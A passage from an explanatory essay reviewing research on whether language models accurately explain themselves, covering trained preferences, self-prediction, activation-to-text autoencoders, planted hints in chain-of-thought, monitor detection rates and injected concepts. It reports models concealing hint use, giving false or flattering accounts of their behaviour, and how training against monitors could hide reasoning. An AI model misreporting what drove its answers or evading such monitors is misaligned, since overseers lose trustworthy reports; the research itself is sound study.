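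It is also unclear why the model gave an explanation instead of saying that it didn't know, but another of the researchers' findings suggests a possible reason. In this model, features that lead it to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, the model declined. When asked the same about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for familiar names were weakly active in Karpathy's case, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined that question too.

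Addition is a very familiar topic, and the model had plenty of information about how people add. It may therefore have treated a question about how it had added as one it could answer. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Preferences that researchers installed

The model did not add the way people usually describe, so an explanation it had learned from people was likely to be wrong. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models about preferences the researchers had trained into them. The design is similar to that of the study of people choosing homes, which one of the researchers, Adam Morris, led.

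The researchers invented preferences for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between apartments, and Thor between refrigerators. Each pair of options differed in five attributes, and the researchers picked a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. They used these weights to work out which option each character would choose in 50 pairs, then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on the resulting 5,000 choices.

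The training material did not include the weights. Because they were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so the model could not have guessed his preferences from common sense.

The researchers then gave the models new pairs and used their choices to estimate the weights they had learned. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice as the character and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models could not infer the weights by looking back at earlier choices.

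| Whose weights, and when the model reported them | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Installed weights, guessed by the original model without the training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Installed weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Installed weights, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the model supplied itself, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights the model supplied itself, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

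The figures are correlations between the reported weights and those that guided the trained models' choices. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54 squared). The researchers then gave the models practice by training them on the correct weights for half of the characters. When they tested the models on the other half, the share rose to about 55%.

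After practising on correct answers, the models came close to the 0.80 and 0.86 that people choosing homes achieved without such practice. So a model can describe its preferences fairly accurately even if it gives a false account of how it adds.

The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence. They come from 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences, such as Jean Valjean, who is choosing a breakfast cereal. A model might use common sense both to choose his cereal and to state the weights, and the stated weights would then partly match the choice even if the report had no connection to it.

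Practice may also have taught the models how to use the scale. Someone who wants quiet should give noise a large negative weight, but a model could at first report a large positive one because noise matters a lot. Learning to add the minus sign would make its reports more accurate without giving it better access to its preferences.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may have incidentally taught the models to state the weights. A model could have learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings and repeat this when asked, while something else in the network determines which apartment it picks. Its report would then be accurate but not grounded in the process that made the choice. To rule this out, researchers have to look at how the model produces its choices and its reports.

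### What differs inside the accurate reporters

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did this with Qwen3 models, whose internals are open to researchers. They trained models of several sizes on characters' choices but never on reporting weights. Early in training, the largest model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its actual preferences. Later in training, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83.

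This kind of model processes text through a stack of layers, each using the results of the layers before it. The researchers removed what training had added to the model, a few layers at a time, to find where the preferences were stored. In the later, more accurate version, the preferences were five or six layers closer to the start.

They then tried to produce this difference deliberately. A smaller model with 40 layers had learned to choose well but could not report its weights accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training only the later layers did not have this effect. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing verbal machinery to use it. The split-brain patient P.S. had a similar problem, because information about the snow never reached the hemisphere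 that spoke.

In a further test, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data, but one started from the early version of the large model and the other from the late version. All the models chose well. The researchers kept the pairs with one accurate reporter (a correlation above 0.9) and one inaccurate reporter (below 0.3).

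The researchers estimated how much each part of the new training contributed to the model's choices and to its reports, then measured the similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and inaccurate ones 0.08. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the full effect, which supports the first result.

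This is evidence that accurate reports and choices partly share a cause, as they should if the reports are grounded. The same process may still produce both accurate and inaccurate reports, since the parts that mattered most for reporting were in layer 38 in both groups. The groups differed in their choices, which relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. So the reporting process may have access to the right preference only in the accurate reporters. Carruthers could accept this, since he also thinks that one process gives true or false reports depending on its evidence.

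The measure cannot yet show whether a particular model is reporting accurately. The accurate reporters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so an accurate reporter one standard deviation below average would score 0.08, the same as a typical inaccurate one. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within a single model, similarity and accuracy correlated at only about 0.20. They suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which reaches the right answer by an ungrounded route. They also tested large Gemma models. In an accurate reporter, they found the preferences in similarly early layers but did not find the late improvement in reporting.

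### Does a model describe itself or AI in general?

The models in these experiments had just learned a few simple preferences. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about more general tendencies that no one had trained into them for the experiment. They used nine existing sets of tests, which measure, for example, how often a model lies under pressure or gives up a correct answer when a user objects. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode.

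They asked each model how often it would behave in a certain way in different situations, and compared its predictions with its measured behaviour. Predicting behaviour isn't quite the same as explaining it, since a model can predict that it will give in to an objection without knowing why. But the two are related, because a model that gives a cause for its behaviour implies that it would behave differently without that cause.

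| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, from a similar description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
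| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. These models therefore had almost no advantage in describing themselves, whereas people choosing homes described their own choices clearly better than observers could.

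A model can only show special knowledge of itself if it differs from other models. To estimate how much there was to know, the researchers used

$$\text{model-specific share}=1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation any predictor could achieve given the noise in the measurements. If $r$ were 0.6 and $c$ were 0.9, the share would be about 56%.

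The share was only about 4% on tests of which academic subjects a model finds hard, so even perfect self-knowledge would hardly have helped. It reached about 97% on tests in which models acted as agents and had to follow rules. On two such sets of tasks, models that had seen the questions predicted their own behaviour slightly better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 compared with −0.09 and 0.02. But other models' answers about themselves predicted that behaviour about as well or better, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21. The models also saw only the start of each task, and it may be hard for anyone to predict a long interaction from its opening.

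The one consistent effect of asking about the model itself was a more flattering answer. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on tests where a high rate is harmful. Training may explain this better than ignorance does, but the researchers could not fully distinguish the two. If a model has the relevant information but gives a more favourable answer anyway, it isn't confabulating.

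Larger, more advanced models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the results are too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Training a model on its own past behaviour improved some of its predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the model could end up describing an earlier version of itself.

The results do not contradict those of Plunkett and colleagues. Their weights were random, so a model could not work them out from general knowledge about AI, and accurate reports must come from something it learned about those weights. When a model describes its ordinary behaviour, general knowledge may account for most of what it gets right.

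Blandfort and Pawar also suggest that when a model responds to a single prompt, its activations may represent the property it has to report, but no single response represents how often the model behaves in a certain way across many prompts. The figures of 0.46 and 0.40, for preferences that the models supplied themselves, lie between these two cases. It would be useful to know whether another model's reports would have fitted those choices equally well.

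### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

The models' predictions were poor, but Blandfort and Pawar got similar ones when they repeated their questions. Psychologists would call such predictions reliable, meaning that they are consistent but not necessarily true. Llama 3.3 70B is an extreme example. It predicted every time that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject, but it did give in, and more often in some subjects than in others.

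Suppose a model's answer about situation $i$ consists of a fixed belief about how AI assistants behave, $g_i$, plus some random variation. If its true rate is $y_i$ and we average many answers, the error is

$$\text{error}=(g_i-y_i)+\text{average variation}.$$

Repeating the question averages out random variation in the model's answers but doesn't correct a fixed error. If the model gives in 40% of the time but believes the rate is 5%, its answers will settle on 5%, and it will be wrong by 35 points however often it is asked. Consistency still matters, because answers that changed completely each time could not all be right. But consistent answers only show that something stable produced them, and that could be a stereotype of AI assistants as easily as the model's own tendencies.

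Agreement between models is also weak evidence, because language models learn from much of the same text, including text about AI, and can easily share a mistaken view of how models behave. Similarly, witnesses who have all read the same newspaper report may agree even if none of them saw what happened.

### Descriptions that identify a state without explaining it

Anthropic says it looks inside its models because there are limits to what anyone can learn by talking to them. But activations are long lists of numbers, and interpreting them takes a lot of work. In 2026 the company's researchers introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English.

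One part of the system, the verbalizer, is a copy of the model that takes an activation and writes a short description of it. A second part, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is

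$$1-\frac{E\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the system does no better than always guessing the average. The scores for three Claude models were about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a high score doesn't show that a description is a good explanation. They imagine a description with two claims. The first is that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the state from the first claim alone, in which case removing the second wouldn't lower the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not lower the score either, as long as the wording led to a similar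 reconstruction.

Researchers could distinguish between these descriptions by intervening on the internal state. If its role is to soften bad news, suppressing it should make the model blunter. The Texas experiment tested a claim about an internal state's role in this way, since the intervention would have failed if that state had played no part in finding the capital.

The developers had measured how the score changed when they removed individual claims from a description. Removing true claims lowered the score more than removing false ones, but among false claims, removing those related to the text lowered it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the original activation rather than truth, and that true claims do well because they are usually closest. The test covered only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about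 what a state does. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training, although training should have reduced it if false claims lowered the score enough.

One objection is that editing a description can change what the model does. When a model was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation included a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The developers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, calculated how the reconstruction changed, and added that difference to the model's activation. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows the word matters, but reply that the experiment established the state's effect on the ending, which the reconstruction score alone would not have done.

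Their argument about the score is convincing, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are mostly false. An untested claim may still be true, and the developers confirmed several of the descriptions by other means. The developers also advise users to look for recurring themes and treat descriptions as hypotheses.

One copy of a model produces these descriptions by interpreting an activation from another copy, so they are not quite self-explanations. They still show why grounding isn't enough to make a report true. The activation causes the description, and a different activation would usually produce a different one, but the description can be wrong about what the activation does.

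Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains its role, and testing the second part by intervention. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that claim. If the edit does change the reconstruction, researchers can apply that change to the model, as with "rabbit" and "mouse", and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

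Some claims will be harder to check than others. One example is the claim that a model believes someone is testing it. When the developers made tests more realistic, descriptions of this belief became less common, as they should if the claim is true. But the same would happen if the state instead represented how artificial the prompt looks, as it might. Researchers can easily see whether a line ends in "mouse", but they cannot observe a model's beliefs directly, and they usually know its hidden aims only if they put them there.

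## Planted hints: does a model's written reasoning name what moved its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and developers have trained some models, known as reasoning models, to write very long ones. The text can help a model reach its answer. A model performs only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, so writing down an intermediate result lets it use that result later, as a person does when multiplying large numbers on paper.

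A model's written reasoning becomes a self-explanation only when someone treats it as an account of what led the model to its answer, and people often do. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that build chain of thought into a model or dataset also treat it as a way to interpret the model. The model that described carrying the 1 had already given its answer, whereas written reasoning comes before the answer and may help produce it, so it might be better evidence of what caused the answer. To test this, researchers need answers with at least one known cause.

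### Planting a cause

Researchers can supply a cause for a model's answer themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A. Then they ask again with a hint added, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint changed its answer, and they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

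Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that features such as an expert's suggested answer swayed the models Turpin's team tested without appearing in the models' reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't have asked shoppers twice this way, because the shoppers would have remembered their first choice.

Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

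The rate varied widely with the kind of hint. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites rates from Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 60% when the hint was someone's opinion and 0% when it was grading code that gave the answer away. METR also found that such rates are sensitive to small details of how a hint is presented, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

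### What the percentage counts

Suppose researchers add a hint to 1,000 questions. The model keeps its original answer on 750 of them and switches to the hinted answer on 250. Its reasoning mentions the hint in 100 of those 250 cases, so the reported rate is 40%.

The 150 silent cases make up 15% of the hinted questions, and the experiment doesn't measure how reliable the model's explanations are on questions without hints. The result therefore doesn't show that 60% of the model's explanations are false. Unchanged answers are usually the majority in real experiments too. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept a correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76% of cases. Many didn't mention the cue in those cases either, but a cue that didn't change the answer may not have been a cause worth mentioning.

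Some of the 250 switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. METR put 198 questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice without any hint. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the correct answers, those 16 would have looked like silent use of the hint. If 50 of the 250 switches in the invented example would have happened anyway, and the model rightly didn't credit the hint for them, excluding them raises the rate from 40% to 50%.

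Like the share of the art tour that visitors recalled, the percentage measures how complete the reasoning is, not whether the claims in it are reliable. Still, a rate of 25% means readers can't assume that the reasoning lists everything that mattered.

### Leaving out a cause and giving a false one

"Because of his experience" is true but incomplete if the director's bias and Tim's experience both influenced her, and false if his experience made no difference. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that planted-hint experiments conflate these two failures. A model carries out many computations in parallel, and a short text can't describe them all, so reasoning that leaves out the hint may still accurately describe other influences on the answer.

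They tested whether reasoning that didn't mention a hint still helped to produce the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning the model writes for each. If $P$ is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect}=P(x_h,c)-P(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=P(x,c_h)-P(x,c).$$

The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is added but the model's old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the model is given the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint. If the probability starts at 10% and rises to 40% with the hint alone and to 35% with the new reasoning alone, the direct effect is 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect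 effect for every model and set of questions they tried.

So the reasoning affected the answer, but it could still be a rationalisation. An argument for C will make the model more likely to answer C, even if the model wrote it only because a professor had favoured C. The same may be true of the shopper who chose the last pair of stockings because it seemed sheerer.

Their other main argument is weaker. They had models answer each question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% for one model. They take the rise with more attempts as a sign that the explanations that left out the hint were incomplete rather than false. But if each attempt independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 attempts would be $1-0.87^{16}$, or about 89%. The other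 87% of attempts could contain any mixture of incomplete and false accounts. With two less conversational kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. The three models were also small and weren't reasoning models.

The clearest examples of false accounts come from asking a model directly. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave out a particular item, such as Einstein, and giving a reason. The models included the expected item more than 99% of the time without the insertion and between 7% and 44% of the time with it, so the insertion caused nearly all the omissions.

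The researchers then asked why the item was missing. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, the models acknowledged it in 1%, 5% and 18% of replies. When it was milder, such as that pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name, they acknowledged it in 14%, 35% and 71%. Other replies not only left out the inserted reason but gave a false one, for example that Einstein overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention.

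The models may have had the real reason available and offered a more presentable one, rather than confabulating. The model that acknowledged 71% of the mild reasons acknowledged only 18% of the hateful ones, although it had the same access to both. Hao and colleagues also found strong activity in the models of a kind they associate with deception and flattery. The low rates may also be partly an artefact, because the researchers report following up all 30,000 samples with inserted text, apparently including those in which the model had listed the item and so had no omission to explain.

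### Hints that take work to use

METR replied to Anthropic by asking whether the reasoning contains enough information for someone to detect what a model is doing. Researchers now call this monitorability. Reasoning can be monitorable even if it doesn't name the factors that produced the output, as a faithful explanation would. METR suspected that Anthropic's hints were too easy, since a model can use "the answer is C" without writing anything down. If the model has to decode a hint step by step, the steps should appear in its reasoning, because it needs them there to work out the hint.

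To test this, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. It kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One harder clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To measure difficulty, METR asked each model to solve the clues immediately, without written reasoning. All the clues it had copied from Anthropic were trivial by this measure.

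METR also used two standards of faithfulness. Reasoning meets the strict standard only if it acknowledges the clue. It meets the relaxed standard if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step in working out the clue's answer. METR illustrates the difference with a clue that reads "7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This reasoning passes only the relaxed standard because it shows how the model did the sum but misstates where the sum came from.

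The models were unreliable on the strict test even with difficult clues, but they almost never failed the relaxed one. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three plausible failures, and it thinks the models may have solved the original problem in those cases. So the reasoning reliably showed the calculation, such as how the model got 23, but not always its source, such as why the model was multiplying 8 by 2.

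METR also gave a second model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and asked whether the first model had used a clue. The second model detected 99.3% of the runs with clues and correctly identified 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well when the clues were trivial, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when nothing in the reasoning leads to it.

The detector's alarms would be less reliable if clue use were rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. METR's set-up probably also made detection easier. Models tended to ignore the clues, so METR forcefully instructed them to use them, which may have led them to mention clues more often. The runs with and without clues also came from different prompts, whereas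 in real use a detector would have to distinguish between answers to similar prompts.

### Newer models

Young repeated the hint experiment in 2026 with 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a recent DeepSeek model, and larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often.

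For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's 39%. To explain the gap, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed since Anthropic tested it. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) shows how much the judge matters by scoring the same cases with a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and had three other models assess any reasoning where it found none.

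| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
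| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The largest disagreement is over the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 often judged that the reasoning hadn't relied on his opinion. If a model writes "the professor thinks C, but let me check" and then argues its way to C, it has named the hint without stating that the hint decided its answer. That is closer to a false account than to an omission, but a phrase search counts it as a success.

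The overall figure also depends on the mix of hints. Hints about unauthorised access changed answers five times as often as hints about the model's supposed earlier answer, so they count for five times as much. If all five kinds counted equally, Claude Sonnet 4's figure would fall from 69.7% to 63.3%.

Most users read a model's final answer and not its reasoning. In a rougher comparison based on keywords, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Whether these models disclose what influenced their answers therefore depends partly on whether the reasoning or the final answer counts as the explanation.

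Tests of later models lend some support to METR's finding about difficulty. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, replicated a similar Google DeepMind study with 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them silently followed simple hints more often than they would have chosen the same answers without hints. The excess ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for GPT-5.5. When the hints required calculation, no model's excess was above 5 points, and models that followed the hints wrote out the calculation.

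This gives METR's result only limited support, because the models rarely followed the complex hints, leaving few chances to catch them using a hint without mentioning it. Dhoot acknowledges that the models may have been unable to decode the hints or less inclined to use them. METR avoided this problem by making models use the clues, but that made the test less natural. The figure for GPT-5.5 is also uncertain because the model's full reasoning isn't public, and a hint missing from the text outsiders can read may appear in the text they can't. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because their full reasoning isn't available.

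### Are easy hints like visual illusions?

Written reasoning reliably includes what the model needs to write down, so it mentions hard hints more often than easy ones. A log of everything that influenced the answer would mention both equally often. The difference suggests that the text is mainly a place to work things out. Researchers learn from the missing easy hints much as they learn how vision combines evidence from the fact that a faint pattern seems to move too slowly. In both cases, the errors also help identify the conditions in which the output deserves less trust.

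But those conditions matter more for written reasoning. Influences that need no working out are common, whereas people seldom have to judge the speed of faint stripes. METR itself warns that reasoning may not reveal whether a model took a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV, or whether it agreed with a user to please them. If the director had asked a model to choose between Tim and Arya, Arya's name could have counted against her without the model writing anything down. The model could have discussed both candidates' experience at length and still not mentioned that her name decided the matter.

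The evidence for accuracy elsewhere is also weaker than it is for vision. METR's evidence comes from artificial clues. It shows that the model's written reasoning contains the steps of a calculation, but not that the reasoning usually identifies what influenced the answer.

The comparison also fails because developers keep changing the models. The Müller-Lyer illusion still works on people as it did in 1889, but training can change what a model writes within weeks, and it can make the reasoning more informative. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 to reason, and the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 32.8 percentage points higher than V3 for monitorability when the hint was unethically obtained information, according to *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes several attempts to train models specifically to write reasoning that reveals such influences.

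Training can also have the opposite effect. Young recounts Anthropic's finding that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. In April 2026, METR reported that a small amount of extra training raised the rate at which models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8% on unfamiliar tasks. The rate is still low, but the increase means that the form of the reasoning depends partly on training and not only on what the task requires. Dhoot found that models often wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have decoded it silently, and he points out that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

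Even without such training, hints that were hard for earlier models are becoming easy for newer ones. Ward, Gould and Woodruff report in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task leading models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. In Dhoot's tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply large numbers without writing out the steps, which most of the other models could not do. A hint that one model has to work through in writing may therefore leave no trace in its successor's written reasoning.

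## Injected concepts: models that detect a change and misname it

When a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal what influenced its answer, someone might ask the model whether anything unusual happened inside it. Researchers can check the reply if they caused the change themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered the activations of Claude models while they were answering and asked whether they noticed, which they sometimes did. Later experiments on other models suggest that a model can correctly report a change and then guess, usually wrongly, what it was.

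### How to inject a concept

To find activations that stand for a concept such as bread, Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a vector, a list of numbers representing what is particular to bread. If $h$ is the model's activations at one layer and $v$ is the vector, an injection replaces $h$ with

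$$h'=h+\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. If the injection is too weak, the model doesn't notice it. If it is too strong, the model talks about the concept instead of answering, or writes gibberish.

Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

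A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

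### What would count as introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

1. The description is accurate.
2. It is grounded, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. The state influences the description internally, and not through text the model has already written.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not simply turn the state into words.

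Injection tests grounding directly, because the prompt is the same with and without it. To meet the third criterion, the model has to say that it detects a thought before it names the concept. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as its typical "amphitheaters", and then said that it did detect a thought. It could have inferred the thought from reading its own sentence. The fourth criterion excludes cases where a model begins "I am thinking about" and ends with "love" only because an injection has made that word more likely. Lindsey asks a yes-or-no question to reduce this risk, but accepts that he has not directly demonstrated the kind of representation the criterion requires.

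An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on such experiments, raises the possibility that the injection inclines the model to talk about the concept, and that saying yes lets it do so. If you pinch someone while asking whether she is in pain, her "ouch" does not show that she has examined her own state. Lindsey also tried inviting the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected one either way. It still detected injections on 18% of 50 trials.

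### An intention that the model never had

In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 which word came to mind as it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. If he injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it more often said that it had intended the word, and it made up a reason for thinking of it. Injecting the concept after the forced answer did not have this effect.

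This resembles the experiment with swapped photographs, since the model accepts a choice it did not make and then explains it. The model's claim that it intended the word seems grounded, because the claim depends on earlier activations, but Lindsey had altered those activations to resemble an intention. The reason the model gives for choosing the word is probably confabulated.

### Why so many wrong answers were "apple"

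In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment on a much larger scale, with 821 concepts and two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They varied the layer and strength of the injection and left out incoherent answers.

| Result | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, from the worst layer to the best | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
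| Named the concept correctly, from the worst layer to the best | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The lack of false alarms doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. A model with a 10% false-alarm rate would give none in 30 trials about 4% of the time. Such a rate could explain Qwen's 3.6%, but not its 53.9%.

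Such a model's reliability depends on which of its statements we count. Suppose it detects 40 of 100 injections, names 10 of those 40 correctly, and gives no false alarms on 100 trials without an injection. Every "yes" is then true, but only 100 of its 160 "no" answers (about 63%) are true, and only 25% of the names it gives are right. So when it says "I detect an injected thought about an apple", we may be able to rely on its claim that a thought was injected but not on its claim that the thought was about an apple.

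The wrong names are the best evidence about the mechanism. A model may output "bread" because it recognises the injected concept or merely because the injection pushes it towards the word, but these two causes should produce different errors. If Qwen could roughly identify the injected concepts, its wrong names should often have been close, such as "river" for "oceans". Instead, 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong names were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is, and then fill in a common, concrete word.

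The scoring made wrong names more likely to be unrelated to the concept, because the grading model was told to accept loosely related names, such as "hamburger" for "food", as correct. But these near misses can't have been common, because the rate of correct naming, which included them, never exceeded 13.9% at any layer. The scoring also can't explain why three-quarters of Qwen's wrong names were the same word.

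Qwen tends to say "apple" by default. When asked to name a word, it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Llama gives it only 0.01%, yet "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong name for an injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald don't explain why.

They also found ways to change how often the models named the concept without changing detection nearly as much. In one experiment, they replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the concept's name, such as "Bread", as if the model had said it. At layer 35, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection rose by less than naming at every layer, and by at most 11.4 points. In another experiment, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Qwen still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the concept less when the injection was at layer 50 or beyond.

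The timing of the answers is also consistent with guessing. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers, while correct ones appeared after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. Qwen seems to say "apple" by default unless the continuing injection pushes it towards the right word in time. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people infer their reasons, although here a real internal signal prompts the guess.

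### Questions that should have got a "no"

Some of Qwen's yes answers may not reflect any such signal. Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen and asked it whether someone had injected a thought into another model. For injections at many layers, it said yes about as often as when they asked about Qwen itself. It had no evidence about the other model, so at those layers an injection may just make it answer yes to questions of this kind. It rarely said yes to plain factual questions that it normally answered no, although it claimed a special interest in fruit 22.7% of the time.

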